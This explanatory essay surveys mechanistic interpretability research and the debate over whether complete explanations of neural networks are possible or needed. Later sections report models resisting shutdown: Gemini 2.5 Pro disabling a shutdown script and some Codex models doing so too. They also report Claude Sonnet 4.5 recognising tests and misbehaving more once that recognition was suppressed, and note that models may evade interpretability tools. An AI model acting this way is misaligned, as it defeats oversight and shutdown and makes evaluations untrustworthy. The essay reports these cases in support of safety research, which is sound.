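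The researchers could not extend the analysis much further. Most of the other 11 neurons have strong connections to many neurons, so no small group of them can be understood separately. The five rules are also approximations, and nobody has calculated the effect of their errors. These errors can grow because the network applies the same weights at every step. For example, if the weight that preserves neuron 2's value were 1.02 instead of 1, a stored maximum could be almost 20% too large after nine steps. Neuron 1 also depends on four other neurons, so errors in any of them affect it.

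### A hand-built network with 99% accuracy

The same idea led to an algorithm for the whole task. ARC built a network by hand that calculates all ten maxima, each leaving out a different number, and uses them to find the second largest with 99% accuracy. This network is more accurate than the trained one but does not explain how the trained one works. The trained network has 16 neurons, too few to contain a separate copy of each of the 22 in the hand-built network. The researchers found no counterpart in the hand-built network for most of the trained neurons.

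The hand-built network's accuracy is also a poor estimate of the trained network's accuracy. It is 99%, which is 3.7 percentage points too high. A mechanistic estimate has to compete with simply running the trained network on random inputs, which would typically give an error no larger than that with about 33 inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the typical error would be about 0.2 points, and an ordinary computer can do the required 29 million or so multiplications in well under a second.

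Networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined every possible set of neurons in 30 small recurrent networks trained to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate. The smallest set that carried the answer, by the study's criterion, had two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Some of this variation comes from the criterion, which uses a fixed threshold that a set can cross after a slight change in the network. During training, the size of the smallest set changed in ten networks while their accuracy stayed the same.

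### Responses to the challenge

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. Since an estimate for a single network could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, then averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. Averaging over networks trained from different random starting points is a better test but takes more compute, and ARC supplies five more such networks.

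Two readers posted partial analyses in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that a simple formula explains 99.2% of the variance in neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, though only about 95% on some subsets of the data. The formula adds a multiple of the largest number so far to a multiple of the second largest, and the multipliers depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This fits ARC's account of neurons 1, 6 and 7, because a maximum that leaves out one number is always either the largest or the second largest. The reader only partly explained how the weights produce this pattern, and had not examined ten of the other neurons or worked out how the network tracks positions.

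Martin Keane studied the whole network. Almost every ablation greatly reduced its accuracy, so it seems to use all its neurons. Keane found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the sequence, and that the output weights convert the hidden state's angle into a position. A second signal, about a quarter as large, indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second largest.

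To simplify the analysis, Keane set every input to zero except the two largest, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests that the missing 4.7% comes from the combined influence of the eight numbers that should not affect the answer. An explanation based only on the two largest numbers would predict 100% accuracy, so it would have to include the effect of the other eight to predict the real figure.

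Keane was asked in a reply to turn the analysis into an estimate by deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. ARC explains in a 2026 overview of its research that a mechanistic estimate must not assume two neurons are correlated in general because they are correlated on 100 samples, since that would be a form of sampling. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step after a large input. With that pattern fixed, every step is linear, and the steps combine into a single linear map for each pair of positions. This is closer to a deduction from the weights, but Keane was unsure whether it met the challenge and did not report a comparison with sampling.

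A commenter on *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by ARC's new executive director, said that a tool called ATLAS computes the accuracy of all three networks from their weights. For the 432-parameter network, the commenter's summary gives an accuracy of 0.953019, which matches the sampled value to all six decimal places. The commenter attributes every error to inputs in which two numbers with neighbouring ranks are too close for the network to tell apart.

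The exact match is a reason for doubt, because a sample average has its own error, and reducing that error to half a unit in the sixth decimal place would take about 180 billion samples. An exact match is more likely if the method sorts the network's errors on the same sampled inputs into categories, which describes the errors without predicting how often they occur. The code is private, and the summary does not compare the method's computation with that of sampling. None of these responses has therefore been shown to meet the challenge.

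ARC's executive director wrote in the same discussion that ARC "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone. This seems to conflict with the claim to understand the two smallest, but researchers analysed those two by hand, and the director was probably discussing methods that could scale to the most capable models. ARC also concedes in its overview that its researchers do not fully understand any non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

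### Earlier claims of full understanding

Researchers had already reported complete explanations of much larger networks. The best-known example is a network trained on modular addition, which Nanda and colleagues described in 2023 as fully reverse-engineered. The modular addition networks that Yip and colleagues studied have 512 neurons in the MLP alone, while the network that ARC could not fully explain has only 432 parameters. Modular addition is easier to explain partly because of its symmetry, since one trigonometric identity covers every pair of numbers. Researchers have not yet found a rule that covers so many cases at once in ARC's network.

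Later work nevertheless revised the explanation of modular addition. Some networks use the "pizza" method instead of the rotation, and Yip and colleagues had to fill in how the MLP performs its part of the calculation. These revisions kept the broad idea of calculating with angles, but the first account had not fully explained how the weights carry out the calculation or which method other networks would learn. Explanations of the related group-operation networks needed similar revision.

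These explanations were also easier to check than an explanation of the 432-parameter network would be. Modular addition has a finite number of inputs, so researchers could run the network on all of them and confirm that their explanation gave the right answers. The second-largest task has continuous inputs, so researchers cannot test every one, and an explanation must predict how often the network fails. ARC acknowledges the work on modular addition, group operations and balanced brackets, but does not think the field is close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks by ARC's stricter standard.

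One earlier result for a trained network is encouraging. ARC estimated the accuracy of the transformer that Gross and colleagues had used for their proofs, which finds the largest of several numbers. According to ARC, the estimate roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst, and it comes much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs do. However, researchers already had an account of that whole network, whereas they have described five of the sixteen neurons in the 432-parameter network.

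In an earlier challenge, Stephen Casper asked researchers to find the secret rule used to label a small transformer's training data. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, Casper marked the challenge as solved with an asterisk, because Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had not found pseudocode for the rule but had made a strong case that recovering it from the network was not tractable.

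## Arguments over whether complete explanation is possible or needed

Researchers have come close to complete explanations only for trained networks that are tiny or perform very regular tasks. Some conclude that large models will never have usable complete explanations, while others think the work is just unfinished. Most of these researchers want explanations in order to make AI systems safer, and they also disagree about whether that requires complete ones.

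### The compression argument

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers want two incompatible things: a detailed description of a huge model, and one short enough for a person to grasp. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

- People can work with an explanation only if they can grasp it, ideally within short-term memory.
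- An advanced model's abilities take up terabytes of weights, and much of that complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right.
- An explanation of a paragraph or so, less than a kilobyte, therefore has to leave those cases out.
- Dangerous failures often occur in those cases.

If this is right, the explanations people can understand will miss much of what matters for safety. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect pedestrians in images, researchers would have solved that problem long ago.

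The size of a language model's weight file is weaker evidence than it seems that the model resists compression, because a network can use many weights to do something simple. In modular addition, for example, one trigonometric identity replaces a table of 12,769 answers. But a language model also has to store many unrelated facts that no short rule can generate, so it is plausible that much of the model resists compression, even if less than its file size suggests.

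Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument depends most on the assumption that a person has to grasp the whole explanation. Suppose a one-sentence rule correctly predicts whether a model will answer yes or no in all but 1,000 of a million cases. Identifying one exception takes about 20 bits, so a list of all of them takes about 2.5 kilobytes. The rule and the list together are complete and too long by their standard, but a computer could easily store and search them. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts describes a more general version, in which faithful explanations become more complex as systems do, until they are useless to us. This version also assumes a human reader.

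The argument therefore doesn't rule out long explanations checked by machine, but someone still has to find the exceptions. Nobody can run a language model on every input, and when Gross and colleagues deduced guarantees from the weights instead, their shorter proofs gave much weaker guarantees. The main obstacle to long explanations is the amount of work needed to find and check them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, with methods that study patterns across many neurons. They compare this to meteorology, which does not track individual molecules. The comparison is imperfect, because a single molecule hardly ever affects the weather, but a rare rule can determine a model's output on the inputs where it applies. A top-down description also compresses, so by their own reasoning it should lose the edge cases too. Williams and colleagues reject the related charge that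 mechanistic interpretability is reductionist. They argue that mechanisms exist at many levels and that a mechanistic approach need not treat the lowest as the most important.

The article also cites the field's past results as evidence. In a 2021 study, for example, the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT had a clear pattern, but it disappeared when researchers switched to another dataset. A 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, took months to find components involved in one task, and these worked less well after a slight change in the task's format. A long tail would produce such results, but they are evidence about particular methods, and better methods may exist.

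Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that people often cannot explain their own choices, such as why they picked a particular parking space. But researchers have much better access to a network than drivers have to their own brains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can read every weight, intervene anywhere and repeat an experiment exactly.

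### The heuristics hypothesis

The 2024 post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* accepts that an explanation may be long, provided people can understand its parts. It hypothesises that a network's computation consists of heuristics whose outputs feed into other heuristics, and that a network generalises by combining them in ways that did not occur in training.

The post argues that features matter only as the inputs and outputs of heuristics, which changes what researchers should look for. Those who train sparse autoencoders often hope to find a model's true features, and worry if a dictionary merges "red" and "triangle" into one entry. On this view, a merged entry is acceptable if people can understand it and the whole set of heuristics is faithful, complete and minimal. Several different sets may qualify, so disagreement between two dictionaries or two circuits for the same network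 would not matter.

The author describes three degrees of success. The weakest is to break down any single run of the model into heuristics that closely reproduce its output. A stronger result would cover all the heuristics for a task, and the strongest would cover every heuristic in the model. The author notes that a list of heuristics for one run may not show what the model would do with a different input. The weakest result would therefore leave a rare heuristic undiscovered until some input activated it.

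One objection is that the hypothesis predicts nothing, because almost any computation can be broken into enough simple rules. But the author thinks one claim is testable, which is that people will be able to understand the resulting list of rules. A critic replied that this claim doesn't follow from the hypothesis, because logic gates are easy to understand but a computer built from them is almost impossible to understand gate by gate.

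The author answered that language models could help interpret the heuristics, that people would probably not need to understand very many at once, and that the list would at least be clearer than the original network. These replies are reasonable for a question about one output. But if a language model condenses 100,000 heuristics into a page, the compression argument applies again to whatever the page leaves out.

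The critic also suggested making the hypothesis more precise, for example by requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others and to influence fewer than five. The author preferred to gather more evidence before adding limits. The suggested limit may be too strict, since the four main components in the weight-sparse circuit for closing quotation marks have 41 connections, or about ten each. However, a component may contain more than one heuristic.

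A dispute about ciphers shows that the hypothesis can explain results that seem to count against it. GPT-4 can decode messages in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It does especially well with 13 places, the most common version online, which suggests memorised rules. With other shifts, it tends to do better when the letters have moved fewer places, which another commenter took as evidence of a real but error-prone algorithm. The author replied that a heuristic for moving one letter by one place, which the model can repeat only a limited number of times, would produce the same result. Researchers cannot tell from accuracy scores which description is right. But the author's version predicts that the network contains a part that turns "a" into "b" and "b" into "c", which they could look for.

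### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, gives two main reasons. First, behaviour alone may not reveal what a model is doing, such as whether it is only pretending to cooperate. Gao compares behavioural tests to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several false assumptions at once. Second, future systems will probably be very different from current ones, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Developers who understand the method have a better chance of seeing the failure coming.

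Both are reasons to understand neural networks better, but not necessarily completely. A programmer using a debugger examines only the part of the program that seems to be failing.

Gao cites the shrinking size of circuits as evidence that full understanding may be attainable. The circuit for GPT-2 small's name task has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and does not explain the MLP layers. In weight-sparse models, about six channels and neurons can account for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. However, researchers trained those models to be easier to interpret, and Gao acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons in them are much less clear than those in the published circuits.

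Gao hopes that this work could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. GPT-1 has about 117 million parameters, roughly 270,000 times as many as the network in *AlgZoo* that ARC could not fully explain. The gap is large, although parameter count is a crude measure of difficulty, especially if researchers can train the model to be interpretable.

Gao also argues that the field can measure its progress. Researchers can use causal scrubbing, or they can replace a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations and check whether performance falls. According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones. This leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the strictest tests cannot yet show whether the field is getting closer to full understanding.

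One commenter on the post doubted that the goal was coherent. If full understanding means one person holding all the relevant detail in mind, it is impossible, because AI systems absorb too much of the world's detail. If it means that a person can answer any question by looking up the relevant parts, a perfect answer still requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong. If a strong but imperfect argument is enough, it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from less ambitious ones. The commenter still wanted most of this research to continue, partly because it seems more likely to apply to very different future systems.

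Another commenter gave a reason to keep reducing the unexplained part. If developers train or select models using a signal from interpretability tools, they favour models that hide the problem from those tools. A deeper explanation could help developers correct the cause and might be harder to evade. On this view, completeness matters in practice because a problem could persist in whatever a tool leaves out. The explanation would also face a harder test than most in this field, because it would have to stay accurate while training pushed against it.

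Full understanding may also require that people can make sense of a model's concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the conjecture that they can the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people could understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as memory aids. The weak form covers only most of it. They offer no argument that either form is true, and they leave the class of systems undefined. Their main worry is "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. Long-tail heuristics are a different obstacle, because there could be too many to study even if each one might be easy to understand.

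### The case for partial understanding

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why Neel Nanda's team stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and judges its methods by results on "proxy tasks", measurable problems in current models that resemble those it expects later. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work this way.

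Their main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing safety tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared just two prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and the simple direction worked better than any they obtained from sparse autoencoders.

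If the direction also represented concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but think it is important to check.

The team's argument also rests on disappointment with more complete methods. Nanda and colleagues cite self-repair, the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, and the growing use of tools and long written reasoning, which makes a model's behaviour depend on many runs of the network. They had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but this proved mostly false. They do not rule out that the ambitious approach could succeed with more time.

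In a footnote to the post, Nanda and colleagues say their overall interpretation is that networks have some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind their behaviour, and "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also affects performance. They think the field's successes come from the legible part and that researchers have made little progress on the rest. They are comfortable with strategies that "ignore/bound" the messy heuristics.

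Ignoring the tail takes no work but provides no guarantee. Bounding it requires a limit on how much the tail can change the output, and useful limits have been hard to prove even for a network with one attention head.

In a 2025 interview, Wiblin, of the podcast *80,000 Hours*, reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* adds that Nanda sees no realistic way to understand models well enough for the robust guarantees some people want, but thinks partial understanding has already been useful for safety. The post says the team is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on its actual goal of making advanced AI go well.

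*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the change of direction, warns that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more likely it is to diverge from the real goal. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this danger with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more strongly that judging research by its effect on a chosen metric leaves too little room for understanding.

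Others object that nobody can predict which research will matter. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, replied to the DeepMind team with the story of Galileo, who improved a telescope that had obvious military uses and then pointed it at the sky. After a reader complained that the story made him sound idly curious, Bau added that the debate over whether the Earth orbits the Sun had shaped Galileo's curiosity. The story is a good argument for basic research but not specifically for complete explanations, because the moons Galileo saw around Jupiter were important evidence long before anyone had a complete account of the solar system.

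The comments on the DeepMind post come closer to the central disagreement. One commenter argued that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could know beforehand that they would be enough. Another replied that the field needs more scientific research, one sign of which is that, if it works, people will know in advance that it will. Complete explanations are attractive largely because they might let people know this in advance.

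### Explanations that only an algorithm can use

A complete explanation might exist in a form that no person could read. ARC accepts this for the advice its estimators would use. Such an explanation would avoid the compression argument because it would include the edge cases without having to be readable by people.

By some definitions, the result would not be an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe explanations as compressions that help people understand something, and point out that a zip file compresses data without helping anyone understand it. Much of this dispute is about what the word "explanation" means. Someone who wants to know how often a model will fail needs an accurate number, but doesn't have to understand every step that led to it.

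Readable explanations matter more when researchers don't yet know what to ask. An algorithm can estimate the probability of a catastrophe only after someone has specified what counts as one. A readable explanation can reveal a problem nobody had thought of, as when researchers noticed that a sparse model's method for counting brackets would fail on long lists.

### What an explanation may leave out

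Philosophers of science have long accepted that good explanations omit detail. Williams and colleagues give the example of a neuron in the brain. One explanation can treat its firing as a single event, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the right amount of detail depends on the explanation's purpose. They cite "Dmitry's Koan", a saying from Vaintrob (2025) that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. That choice matters for the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Removing all the supposedly unneeded parts raised its average loss only modestly, but removing some combinations of them could disable it.

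Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that a mechanistic explanation should trace a continuous chain from cause to effect, with no gaps. The two requirements are compatible if we distinguish a coarse description from an incomplete one. An explanation of a thermostat can treat the switch as one part and ignore its atoms, but it cannot leave out the switch. Feucht and colleagues made their account of addition coarser by combining 28 neurons into six groups. The Othello patterns with no known detector are a gap, because nobody knows what handles them.

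An explanation can legitimately leave some things out because of the question it answers. Williams and colleagues note that some explanations are contrastive, meaning they explain why one thing happened rather than another. Arora and colleagues asked why a model predicts "is" rather than "are", so their circuit could leave out the components that make the model predict a verb at all.

### Uses that tolerate a residual

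Researchers can find a cause of a behaviour even when much of the model remains unexplained. Google DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Other causes might exist, but the instruction would still have made a difference. Researchers can also steer a behaviour without a complete explanation, because they can test the result directly, though only on the inputs they try.

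The explanation from the same investigation was good enough to change one model's behaviour in the tests, but it did not establish that other models would behave the same way. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

Ruling out a rare failure is much harder than showing that a component causes a behaviour, which takes one good example. It requires showing that no component will cause the failure on any input, including components and inputs that nobody has examined. An explanation of 99% of a model's behaviour does not rule out the failure unless something also limits what the other 1% can do. A proof could establish that limit without anyone understanding every part, or a separate safeguard could block the harmful action whatever the model computes.

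Some decisions, such as whether to release a model, fall between these cases because they require confidence but not certainty. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that safety needs a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. If three methods each miss 10% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.1%. But if 5% of dangerous models have a problem that none of the methods can detect because of where it is in the network, the portfolio misses at least 5%, which is at least 50 times as many as if the errors were independent.
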